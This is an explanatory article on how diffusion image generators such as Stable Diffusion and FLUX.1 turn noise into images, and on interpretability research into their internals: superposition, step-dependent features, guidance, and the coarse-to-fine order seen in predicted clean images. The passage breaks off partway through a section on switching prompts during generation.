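# Diffusion models as black boxes: why image generators are hard to inspect, and how researchers look inside

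## How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

A diffusion model is a program that makes images by removing noise. It starts from an array of random numbers, which would look like television static on a screen, and runs a neural network on it repeatedly. Each time, the network estimates which part of the array is noise, and a formula removes some of it. After a few dozen to a thousand rounds, a picture is left. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the method in 2015, using ideas from the physics of systems out of equilibrium. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that it could produce high-quality images. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image, three well-known families of image generators with downloadable weights, all work this way.

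People often call diffusion models black boxes, although anyone who has a model's files can save every number the program computes on the way to an image. Those numbers come without an explanation of why the image contains a dog, or why the dog stands on the left. Researchers who look for that explanation study different parts of the model, and their work is hard to follow without knowing what those parts are.

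### Adding noise to real images

Training starts from real images and spoils them. For a single pixel the rule is

x_t = αx_0 + σε

Here x_0 is the clean value, ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and x_t is the noisy value at step t. The factor α sets how much of the image survives and σ sets how much noise goes in. Both depend on t. In the classic version α² + σ² = 1, so the overall spread of the values stays roughly the same while the mixture shifts from image to noise. Researchers call this the forward process. (Notation varies: Ho and colleagues write √ᾱ_t where this formula has α.)

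Ho and colleagues rescaled pixel values from the usual 0 to 255 to the range from −1 to 1, and used 1,000 steps. With their settings, α falls to about 0.006 by the last step, which leaves almost nothing of the original image. The formula also gives the noisy image at any step directly, so a training program doesn't have to compute the earlier steps. The forward process has nothing to learn, so the model is trained only to reverse it.

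### Learning to estimate the noise

The neural network that reverses the noising process is called the denoiser. In each round of training, the program picks an image, a step t and a fresh set of noise values ε, mixes them by the formula above, and feeds the result to the denoiser together with t. The denoiser returns an estimate of the noise, ε̂, with one number for every number in the input. The program then computes the squared difference between ε̂ and ε and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce this difference. The same network handles every step, from slightly noisy images to nearly pure noise.

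This objective has no term for objects, depth, lighting or composition. If the trained network computes something about depth, it does so because depth helped to separate image from noise. Nobody specified where in the network to do that computation or what form it should take.

### The predicted clean image

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture. Solving the forward formula for x_0 gives x_0 = (x_t − σε)/α. During generation the true ε does not exist, so the denoiser's estimate takes its place:

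x̂_0 = (x_t − σε̂)/α

The result x̂_0 is the predicted clean image, and a program can compute it at every step. Suppose one pixel has the noisy value x_t = 1.0 at a step where α = 0.6 and σ = 0.8, and the denoiser returns ε̂ = 0.5. Then x̂_0 = (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1.0, which is full brightness on the scale from −1 to 1. If the denoiser had returned 0.8 instead, the pixel's predicted value would be 0.6, a light grey.

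The error in the predicted clean image is the error in the noise estimate multiplied by σ/α, so minimising one is equivalent to minimising the other, as *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) states. The multiplier is 1.33 in the example above, but more than 150 at the noisiest of the 1,000 steps, where a tiny error in the noise estimate changes the predicted image a great deal. Despite this equivalence, when Ho and colleagues tried a network that predicts the clean image directly, it gave worse samples in their early experiments.

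Because training minimises a squared error, an ideally trained denoiser's prediction x̂_0 is the expected clean image given x_t, a standard result given in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025). This is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, with likelier images counting for more. Suppose two images fit the noisy one equally well, and a certain pixel is white (1.0) in one and black (−1.0) in the other. The best estimate for that pixel is 0, a middle grey that neither image contains. Predicted clean images are therefore blurry at high noise levels, where many different images are still possible. More training would not remove this blur, because it comes from the objective.

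### The sampling loop

If the first predicted clean image is only an average, a generator cannot stop there. It moves a little way towards the estimate and then runs the denoiser again on the slightly cleaner state. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote this update in a form that shows its ingredients. In the notation used above, and with z for a fresh random number and s for the amount of fresh noise, it reads

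x_next = α_next x̂_0 + √(σ_next² − s²) ε̂ + s z

The first term is the predicted clean image, scaled to the next noise level. The second adds back part of the noise the denoiser just estimated, and the third adds new noise. Continuing the example with s = 0, if the next level has α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, the pixel becomes 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. This value goes back into the denoiser with those of all the other pixels. The next estimate may well differ from the last because the surrounding pixels have changed too. The process repeats until the noise level reaches zero, which completes the image.

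The choice of s separates two families of samplers, the rules for going through the steps. Ho and colleagues' original sampler adds fresh noise at every step except the last. Song and colleagues set s to zero throughout, which makes the procedure deterministic. Their sampler works with the same trained network and can skip most of the steps, so it produced good images 10 to 50 times faster. The original sampler took about 20 hours to make 50,000 images of only 32 × 32 pixels on a single graphics card.

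A seed is the whole number from which software generates its random numbers. It carries no information about content, so seeds 41 and 42 have nothing in common. With a deterministic sampler, the seed fixes the starting noise and the starting noise fixes the image, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) explains. This holds as long as the prompt, weights and settings stay the same. A random sampler adds fresh noise along the way, so the starting noise alone doesn't determine the image. The seed still reproduces the image because it reproduces the added noise too. Song and colleagues also observed that with a deterministic sampler, the same starting noise gives images with similar large-scale features even when the number of steps changes, which is not true of the original sampler.

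Repeatability is very useful for studying these models. A researcher can generate an image, generate it again from the same noise with one thing changed inside the network, and attribute any difference between the two images to that change.

Many newer generators use a variant called rectified flow, or flow matching. According to *DiTailed* (2026), these models learn straight paths between noise and data, so they need fewer steps. The mixture is x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, with t running from 0 to 1, and the network estimates the velocity v = ε − x_0 instead of the noise. The predicted clean image can still be computed as x̂_0 = x_t − t v̂. Lai and colleagues treat the noise-removal view and the flow view as descriptions of the same process, and most of what follows applies to both.

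### From prompt to pixels

The loop so far would produce some plausible image, with no say over which. A text-to-image system surrounds it with further components.

**The text encoder** turns the prompt into lists of numbers, roughly one list per word or word fragment (a token). Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine two kinds of encoder: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and T5, a language model. More recent systems use larger models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that uses Qwen3-VL, a complete vision-language model, as its encoder. The encoder's weights stay frozen while the image generator trains.

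Some systems put another model in front of the encoder to rewrite the prompt. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-6 expands a short request into a detailed specification, with the wording, typography and position of each element. *Lens* (2026) describes a similar component, a "Reasoner" that rewrites vague requests. The rewritten prompt is ordinary text that partly explains why the picture looks as it does, so an investigator should find out which prompt the denoiser actually received.

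**The latent** is a compressed form of the image. Running a large network many times over every pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* by first training an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses images and a decoder restores them. The diffusion model then works entirely on the compressed version. In a common configuration, an image of 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each (196,608 numbers) becomes a latent of 32 × 32 positions with four values each (4,096 numbers). According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all large image and video generators now work on latents. The formulas above stay the same, except that x now stands for a number in the latent, and no single number in the latent is a brightness value.

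**The denoiser** comes in two designs. Until about 2023 the usual one was the U-Net, a network built mainly from convolutions, which combine each position with its neighbours. A U-Net shrinks its representation of the image in stages to a small bottleneck, then expands it back to full size. Skip connections link the shrinking side to the expanding side to preserve fine detail. They also let information reach the output without passing through the bottleneck, so an analysis of the bottleneck alone can miss that information. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, in which each image position computes weights over the prompt's tokens and takes in a weighted mixture of them.

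*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. This diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small square patches and treats each one as a token. With patches of 2 × 2, a latent of 32 × 32 positions becomes a sequence of 256 tokens. Every layer lets each token draw on all the others, and the sequence keeps the same length and width throughout, so there is no bottleneck to inspect. The design also has much less built-in spatial structure than a convolutional network and has to learn spatial relations from the data, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out. It still beat earlier diffusion models on the standard ImageNet benchmarks of the time, and larger versions did better.

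Peebles and Xie's model took a category label as its input. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, introduced a transformer that takes text instead and processes text and image tokens together, with up to 8 billion weights. The MOSS-Image generator, which has 5 billion weights, also puts text and image tokens through the same attention operation. In these models, image tokens draw on text tokens within this joint attention rather than in a separate cross-attention layer.

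**Classifier-free guidance** strengthens the influence of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blanked out the label at random during training, so that one network learned to estimate noise both with and without it. Text-to-image systems do the same with the prompt. At each generation step the program runs the denoiser both ways and exaggerates the difference:

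ε̂ = ε̂_empty + g (ε̂_prompt − ε̂_empty)

With g = 1 the formula gives the ordinary estimate with the prompt, and larger values push beyond it. In the worked pixel, ε̂ = 0.5 could have come from a denoiser that returns 0.70 without the prompt and 0.65 with it, with g = 4, since 0.70 + 4 × (−0.05) = 0.50. The pixel's predicted clean value is then 0.73 without the prompt, 0.80 with it and 1.0 after guidance. The guided value lies outside the range of the two estimates, so a guided x̂_0 is no longer an average over compatible images, even for a perfect denoiser. Guidance also reduces variety, and Ho and Salimans present the method as a trade-off between the quality of individual samples and their diversity. Each step now also produces two sets of internal numbers to record, one with the prompt and one without.

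**The decoder** runs once, at the end, and turns the finished latent into pixels. It also adds some of the image's fine texture, because Rombach and colleagues trained their autoencoder partly with an objective that rewards locally realistic patches. Studying the denoiser will not explain that texture.

### What one can record

A researcher with the weights can save four kinds of numbers from a generation.

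| Quantity | What it is | Can one look at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy latent | The state that passes from one denoising step to the next | Yes, through the decoder, though noise dominates early on |
| Predicted clean image | The estimate x̂_0 of the finished image at one step | Yes, through the decoder |
| Activations | The numbers inside the denoiser during one run | Not directly |
| Weights | The numbers that training fixed, the same for every image | Not directly |

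The largest model of Peebles and Xie has 28 layers, each of which outputs 1,152 numbers for each of the 256 tokens. Counting only the layers' outputs, each run produces about 8.3 million activations, compared with 4,096 numbers in the latent. The program discards the activations after every run. With the simple samplers described above, the next step receives only the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded prompt. (Some faster samplers also keep estimates from earlier steps.) A later step must therefore get an earlier step's results from the noisy latent or compute them again. Outsiders have neither the weights nor the activations of proprietary systems such as GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana Pro, so research of this kind depends on open models.

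The phrase "latent space" is often confusing in this literature because researchers use it for several of these things. *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, distinguishes three spaces. X-space holds the noisy images of a model that works directly on pixels. Z-space holds the noisy latents of a model that works on compressed images. H-space holds the activations inside the U-Net, layer by layer and step by step. A claim that "the latent space encodes age" can mean that age is readable from the compressed image or from the network's activations, which are different findings. Other papers don't always use these names the same way. *SCALEX* (2025), a method for finding concepts in these models, uses H-space only for the middle layer of the U-Net. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) also counts the encoded prompt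 as a possible latent space, and notes that the internal states change at every step, so a diffusion model has a separate internal space for each step. The terms "noisy latent" and "activations" avoid most of this confusion.

"Interpretability" has no fixed definition either. Lakhani and colleagues use it for insights into a model's internal mechanisms that a human can understand, and "explainability" for analyses that clarify an output after the fact without examining the mechanism. They also separate global questions about patterns across the whole model, such as how the denoiser represents depth, from local questions about a particular result, such as why a dog stands on the left. Their review covers 81 studies found through searches in March 2025. Of these, 35 analyse latent spaces in one of the senses above, 16 trace outputs back to training data and 14 examine how the image develops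 over the denoising steps. The great majority of the models studied were U-Nets, which means much of the evidence about how diffusion models work inside comes from a design the newest generators no longer use.

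## Why the recorded numbers do not explain the picture

A diffusion model can be a black box in two senses. The company that made it may keep the weights private, so outsiders see only the prompt and the resulting image. But even when anyone can download the weights and record every activation, nobody can say what most of the numbers represent.

### Closed products

Some of the most widely used image generators are black boxes in the first sense. Google announced in February 2026 that it would put its Nano Banana 2 model into more than half a dozen products, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 with speed, image quality improvements* (2026). The architecture entry in the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), names Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model and refers readers to that model's card.

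OpenAI declined to say whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive method (which produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text) or a mixture of the two, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists broad sources of training data and describes safety checks on prompts, uploaded images and finished pictures, but contains nothing about the architecture or any intermediate state. An outsider therefore can't tell whether these products have denoising steps to inspect. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) also describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web while making an image, so the reason for a detail in a 2.0 image may lie outside the image generator.

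*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what AI developers disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added indicators and companies, which may explain part of the fall. Midjourney, whose main product is an image generator, tied for the lowest score at 14. The index assessed OpenAI on o3 and Google on Gemini 2.5, according to the list in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), so their scores reveal little about their image generators.

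Most published work on the internals of image generators uses a few open models: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, SDXL Turbo (a fast variant that can finish an image in one step), FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The findings may also hold for closed products, but nobody outside the companies can check. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi attribute the concepts they found mainly to the denoising objective, so they expect similar ones to form in other denoiser designs. Their argument doesn't apply to a product that isn't trained by denoising.

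### One neuron, several meanings

An obvious way to start inspecting an open model is to pick one neuron and find out which images make it active. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) tried something similar on one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*. They chose a channel, which is one of the numbers the layer computes at every image position, and repeatedly adjusted a latent to make that channel as active as possible.

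The resulting images for channel 25 mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and the dataset images that activated it most showed dogs, cats and bears. One could call this an animal channel, but channel 1214 is harder to label. Its images showed butterfly-like shapes at a nearly noise-free step, and patterns that changed with the seed at two noisier steps. The optimisation drove both channels to about three times the top of their normal range, so these images may partly show inputs that never occur in ordinary use.

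The usual explanation for such mixtures is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, a particular pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features:

- fur = (1, 0)
- petals = (−0.5, 0.87)
- brick = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's value changes for all three features, so it has no single meaning. A later layer can still recover each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's pattern and adding the products. If only petals are present, the petals reading is 1 and the other two are about −0.5, which the later layer can ignore because they are negative. If petals and brick occur at the same position, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the readings for petals and brick are each 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement works well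 only if few features are present at once.

Both *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) caution that mixed neurons do not prove superposition. In a layer of two neurons, two features could lie along the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from superposition and how much comes from features that don't line up with single neurons.

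Some neurons are also quite easy to interpret. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini model describe what the images that most activated a neuron had in common, then tested whether it could use the description to recognise matching images. In FLUX.1, neurons generally scored lower than the features found by a sparse autoencoder, the standard tool for separating superposed features, but several scored extremely well. Interpreting neurons one at a time will therefore work occasionally, but it won't give a general account of the model.

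### The same weights at every noise level

A label for a feature may also hold at only some of the denoising steps. The weights stay the same, but in FLUX.1 the step number adjusts the computation inside each block. Simplified, a sub-layer there computes

y = x + g · F(a · norm(x) + b)

Here x is the incoming activation, norm rescales it to a standard size, and F is a small network with fixed weights. The values a, b and g depend on the step and on a summary of the prompt. A neuron in F might take a single value and pass it on only if it is positive. For a normalised input of 0.5, this neuron is active when a = 2 and b = −0.5, since 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, but inactive when a = 1 and b = −0.8, since 1 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

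In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) measured how much the balance shifts by tracing what influenced 20 chosen image features in a version of FLUX.1 that finishes in four steps. The text positions supplied 89.9% of the influence at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Suppressing a group of text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing the same group during the last two steps never removed it. The shift was weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the text positions still supplied about a third of the influence at the end, so the timing found in one model may not apply to another.

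Tinaz and colleagues saw a related change in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older U-Net model. Early in the process, strengthening a concept linked to a cartoon look rearranged the scene without making it look like a cartoon. Strengthening the concept in the middle produced the cartoon style without changing the layout, and strengthening it near the end altered only fine texture.

A full description of a feature must cover every step. Szokalski and Modrzejewski calculate that this would take 1,000 visualisations per feature for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the explanation would be nearly as complex as the model. They examined at most three steps for each feature, choosing those where it was most often active. Even so, one feature clearly showed a human figure at two of its three steps but gave only plain images at the third.

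### Intermediate images without reasons

Researchers can look at the partly finished picture without having to label neurons, but it doesn't show why the model drew what it did. For example, FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. The predicted clean images could show at which step the red appears, but not whether the text encoder lost the word "white", guidance was too weak, or something else overrode the request.

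Mazur and colleagues had to examine the model's activations to find a likely cause. The words "stop sign" activated features associated with red, and these raised a red feature in the image positions more than "white" lowered it. In the first three prompts of this kind that they studied, for a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, the unmodified model produced the requested colour in only 16.7% of images.

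The numbers passed between steps have the same limitation. A noise estimate of 0.5 could be the sum of contributions of 0.7 and −0.2, or of 0.1 and 0.4, but the latent passed to the next step reflects only the total.

### Paths around the point under study

Editing the activations at a promising place in the network may barely change the image, because the same information can also travel by another route. Tinaz and colleagues may have run into this problem when they edited the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion's U-Net to move objects into a chosen quarter of the picture. The edits worked at the early stage of generation, but only at high strength. The researchers suspect that the skip connections around the bottleneck diluted the effect, but the weak response could have other causes.

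They name classifier-free guidance as a second possible leak, because they edited only the run with the prompt and left the run with an empty prompt unchanged. But within a single step, guidance also amplifies the edit. The pixel in the earlier example had noise estimates of 0.70 without the prompt and 0.65 with it, which gave a guided estimate of 0.50 at a guidance strength of 4. If an edit lowers the prompted estimate to 0.60, the guided estimate falls to 0.70 + 4 × (−0.10) = 0.30, so a change of 0.05 becomes one of 0.20. The result still depends on the 0.70, though, which the activations of the prompted run can't explain. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium covers only the prompted run.

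Moving to diffusion transformers would only partly fix the leakage through skip connections, although Tinaz and colleagues believe it would deal with the problem. In FLUX.1, each sub-layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so what earlier layers added can bypass a later layer unchanged. Editing one layer's output changes one of many terms in that total and leaves the earlier layers' contributions in place.

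### Mixed streams and the size of the record

Diffusion transformers add another difficulty because they mix text and image information. FLUX.1 begins with 19 double-stream blocks, in which text and image positions have separate weights but exchange information through joint attention. Another 38 single-stream blocks then process everything as one sequence with shared weights. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", after a single block the position that started as "bat" can contain information from "baseball", "table" and patches of the image. Its activations no longer represent one word alone, and they can carry the meaning of another token.

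Mazur and colleagues modelled only double-stream blocks, where a link from text to image still has a clear meaning. Their main case studies covered 16 of the 57 blocks. Modelling the single-stream blocks, which make up two thirds of the total, would have meant training 38 more networks, and that exceeded their computing budget.

The amount of data is also a problem. At 512 × 512 pixels, FLUX.1 has 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, or 1,536 in all. Each of its 57 blocks produces one output per position, so one run of the denoiser produces 87,552 outputs, each a list of thousands of numbers. Four steps produce about 350,000 such lists. The FLUX.1 Dev version needs at least 20 steps, according to Shabalin and colleagues, and 20 steps produce about 1.75 million lists for a single picture.

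Software can search a record of this size, but detailed explanations take a lot of computing time. Mazur and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to trace the causes of one feature at one position and one step. For features in the image positions, identified earlier features accounted for 46% of the influence in the simplified result. Another 30% came from error terms, which stand for what the method failed to capture or had to cut off.

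The denoiser is also only one component of an image generator. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the text encoder, the guidance, the decoder and the many steps offer far more places to intervene than a language model does, and that existing methods are fragmented because each suits a particular part or design. In a small demonstration on SDXL Turbo, they trained edits that add glasses to a character. The edit succeeded on the shrinking side of the U-Net for Simba, but worked best on the expanding side for Jack Sparrow. Two characters are too few to generalise from, but the difference shows that a location found with one prompt needs checking with others.

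### Where researchers have looked

The review by Lakhani and colleagues gives a rough overview of this work up to March 2025. Their searches returned 1,489 records, or 1,281 after the first removal of duplicates. Of these, 64 met their criteria. They added 17 more papers, mainly by following citations, bringing the total to 81.

| Main subject | Studies |
|---|---|
| Latent spaces, including activations | 35 |
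| Data attribution | 16 |
| Denoising dynamics | 14 |
| Other subjects | 16 |

Of the 16 studies under the broad label "data attribution", ten concern the influence of the prompt or another input given at generation time, only five concern the influence of training images, and one identifies which type of model made an image. The review excluded work that treats the diffusion model as a black box, so these counts would not include studies that examine closed products from the outside.

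Stable Diffusion's U-Nets alone appeared in 35 of the studies, and diffusion transformers in only four. Researchers have since studied transformers much more, as in the work on FLUX.1. *FairFlow* (2026), a study of stereotypes in these models, cites several layer-by-layer analyses of diffusion transformers, some of which found that only a subset of layers contributes strongly to matching the image to the prompt. Researchers still study the older U-Nets too, as in the channel study and the spectacles demonstration, both from 2026.

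Earlier studies typically tested for one property at a time. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) instead trained a language model to use activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to answer open questions about the final image. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, a question might be about the letter's colour, which the prompt does not specify. Six steps into a 28-step generation, the system answered more accurately than a vision-language model that was given the decoded prediction of the clean image. In the paper's examples, the relevant details were still blurred or invisible in that prediction. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the system had trained on about 2.5 million questions and answers of this kind, while the vision-language model was a general-purpose one.

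## What the partly denoised images show

The blurred predictions in that comparison are still the easiest part of a generation to inspect. Viewing them requires only the model's own decoder, without labeling neurons or training another network. They show the order in which an image takes shape fairly well, but a viewer has to choose the right picture to decode and know why it is blurred.

### Two pictures of the same step

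At each denoising step, a researcher can decode either the noisy latent or the predicted clean image. At a step where α = 0.6 and σ = 0.8, the noisy latent contains more noise than image, and the decoded picture is mostly grain. The decoder was trained on the latents of real images, so it renders noisy ones unreliably.

The predicted clean image is the result of subtracting all of the estimated noise at once. This assumes that the noise estimate would stay the same for all the remaining steps, as Gandikota and Bau (2025) explain in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*. They decoded the noisy latents and the predicted clean images for the prompt "picture of a dog", using the image generator SDXL and distilled versions of it, which are faster models trained to finish in a few steps. The noisy latents looked much the same in all the models, but the predicted clean images differed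 clearly because those from the distilled models already had most of their final structure after one step.

The same technique helped with a missing object. When asked for a dog and a cat sitting on a sofa, SDXL drew only a dog. The predicted clean image at an intermediate step contained a cat's face, which later disappeared. This suggests that the word "cat" did have an effect, even though the finished image didn't show it.

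### Why large shapes appear first

Signal processing explains the order. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that repeat once or twice across the picture to fine ones that repeat hundreds of times. A pattern's frequency f is the number of times it repeats across the picture. Low frequencies make up the large shapes, and high frequencies make up edges and texture.

In natural images, the power at frequency f (the average squared strength of those waves) falls roughly as A/f², where A is a constant that depends on the images. Random noise has the same power at every frequency, which can be set to 1. Multiplying a signal by a number multiplies its power by the square of that number. In the noisy image x_t = αx_0 + σε, the image therefore has power α²A/f² and the noise has power σ². The image is stronger than the noise wherever α²A/f² is greater than σ², which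 means at frequencies below

f* = √A · α/σ

Halving σ/α doubles f*. For a rectified flow model, where α = 1 − t and σ = t, and with √A set to 16 for illustration, the limit moves like this:

| t | σ/α | f* (waves across the picture) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 32 |

A pattern of four waves across the picture has light and dark bands that are each one eighth of the picture's width. Bands of that size are fine enough to place a horizon or a body, but too wide to place an eye.

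*Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022) gave an early version of this explanation. Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, checked it on a set of photographs and found that power fell as 1/f^2.454, somewhat faster than the textbook 1/f^2. He thinks the smooth surfaces of man-made objects may be responsible. With his exponent, halving σ/α multiplies f* by about 1.76 instead of 2. He also stresses that the relationship holds only on average over many images, and that frequencies go from visible to hidden gradually.

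*Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (Xiao, Yariv and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the mathematics by assuming that the strengths of different frequencies are independent random numbers drawn from bell curves. Under that assumption, an ideal prediction of the clean image has, on average, a fraction 1/(1 + (f/f*)²) of the full power at frequency f. This is 80% at half of f*, 50% at f* and 20% at twice f*, so fine detail fades in gradually over many steps.

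### The same order in a compressed latent

This derivation applies to pixels, but most generators denoise latents, and the result holds only approximately for them. According to *Scale-wise Distillation of Diffusion Models* (2025), the frequency spectrum of Stable Diffusion 3.5's latents also roughly follows a power law, except that the highest frequencies are slightly stronger than the law predicts. At t = 800 out of 1,000, noise hides any detail too fine for a 32 × 32 grid, although the full latent is 128 × 128.

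Skorokhodov, Girish and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders*, found a larger departure in a family of autoencoders they trained, of the type used with FLUX. The latents had much stronger high frequencies than the original images, especially when each position held more values. If the spectrum were completely flat, noise would hide all frequencies at the same rate and there would be no coarse-to-fine order. When they deleted the high frequencies from the latents and decoded the result, the pictures quickly deteriorated, while the same deletion in pixels did little harm. A fine pattern in the latent can therefore affect more than fine detail in the picture, so f* for a latent does not translate directly into the size of a visible object.

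Even so, coarse structure mostly does appear before fine detail in practice. Xiao and colleagues ran the early steps of FLUX.1 Dev at a lower resolution and switched to full resolution at the point where their theory predicts that finer detail emerges from the noise. This made generation 1.66 times as fast but lowered the score on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, from 0.698 to 0.654. The early steps apparently make little use of fine detail, though leaving it out makes images match their prompts somewhat less well.

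*Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) measures the order in the predicted clean latents themselves. For each band of frequencies, it compares the prediction X̂ with the finished latent X_0:

γ = 1 − |X_0 − X̂|² / |X_0|²

If a wave is in the right place at half its final strength, γ is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. For high frequencies, γ rose gradually and reached 1 only at the very end of the process.

### Blur as an average

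Noise hides fine detail, but early predictions can also blur large objects. Suppose a noisy image is compatible with two equally likely finished pictures. One has a cat on the left of a pale floor, and the other has the same cat on the right. The floor has brightness 0.6 and the cat −0.8, on the scale from −1 to 1. The best prediction under squared error is the average of the two pictures, so a pixel in either cat's place gets 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1. The prediction shows two faint grey cats, although each finished picture contains only one.

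How long the two ghosts last depends on how much the pictures differ. Let D² be the sum of the squared pixel differences between them. If someone adds noise to one of the pictures and asks which it was, the median odds in favour of the correct answer are exp(α²D²/2σ²) to 1. The formula also applies to an ideal sampler, which has no correct picture to recover but passes through noisy states with the same statistics. If each cat covers 100 pixels, 200 pixels differ by 1.4 each, and D² = 392.

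The odds that the cat is on the left are only 1.6 to 1 at α/σ = 0.05, about 7 to 1 at 0.1, and more than 2,500 to 1 at 0.2. When they are 7 to 1, the pixel on the left is 7/8 × (−0.8) + 1/8 × 0.6 = −0.625, which is close to the cat's value of −0.8. The pixel on the right is 0.425, which is close to the floor's value of 0.6. If two pictures differ only in four pixels of the cat's collar, by 0.5 each, then D² = 1. The odds then reach 7 to 1 only when α/σ is about 2, some 20 times higher than for the cat's position, so the position is settled long before the collar.

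A real prediction may not look like a blend of the possible images. In a latent diffusion model, the averaging happens in the latent, and the decoder may not turn the average of two cat latents into an image of two transparent cats. Guidance also pushes the prediction away from the average, which can make the prediction look more definite than it is.

The cat's face on the sofa may have been a ghost, which reflected some chance of a cat at that noise level and faded as a picture without one became more likely. Gandikota and Bau describe it as the model changing its mind, but if the face was a ghost, there was no decision to reverse. The predicted images alone aren't enough to tell which account is right.

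### Which parts each stage adds

Park, Ju and Lee (2024) looked at the stages more systematically in *Explaining generative diffusion models via visual analysis for interpretable decision-making process*. They used a latent diffusion model with a U-Net and 30 deterministic steps. Their DF-RISE tool uses only the denoiser's inputs and outputs. It blanks out parts of the noisy latent with random masks, runs the denoiser again and scores how closely the structure of the new noise estimate matches that of the original. It then adds up the masks, each weighted by its score, to produce a heat map of the regions that matter most to the estimate.

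For a prompt about an astronaut riding a horse, the early maps highlighted the two heads, and later maps spread to the bodies and surroundings. For other prompts, the maps started with a bear's head and a bicycle's handlebars. To check the maps, Park and colleagues deleted the highlighted regions first and measured the damage. This scored 0.80, compared with 0.66 for random deletion. The table's column heading marks higher scores as better, but its caption describes lower scores as better. The heading makes more sense, since the underlying measure rises as images get worse.

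Another of their methods keeps 30 steps but puts most of them in one stage, either early (roughly t = 999 to 700) or late (roughly 200 to 0). They tried it on 50 prompts such as "car moving down the street", each with a subject, a relation and an object, and scored how strongly the image related to each part of the prompt.

| Steps concentrated | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 21.61 | 2.99 | 17.61 |
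| Early | 19.98 | 3.04 | 18.51 |
| Late | 21.30 | 2.40 | 17.98 |

Rushing through the early stage weakened the relation, which fits the idea that arrangement is settled early. The other differences are small, and the table has no margins of error. The experiment shows what gets worse when the sampler rushes a stage, which may differ from what that stage normally adds. Its scores use the U-Net's internal representation, so it doesn't rely only on visible images. The third tool, DF-CAM, also uses internal activations and gradients.

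### Switching the prompt partway

A more direct test is to change the prompt during generation and see whether the change still has an effect. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025), Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues start with a neutral prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person". At a chosen step they switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" and let the generation finish. They then use a vision-language model to check whether the person in the image is old. Repeating this for every possible switching step, with 100 seeds, gives a curve of how often the concept still appears in the image.

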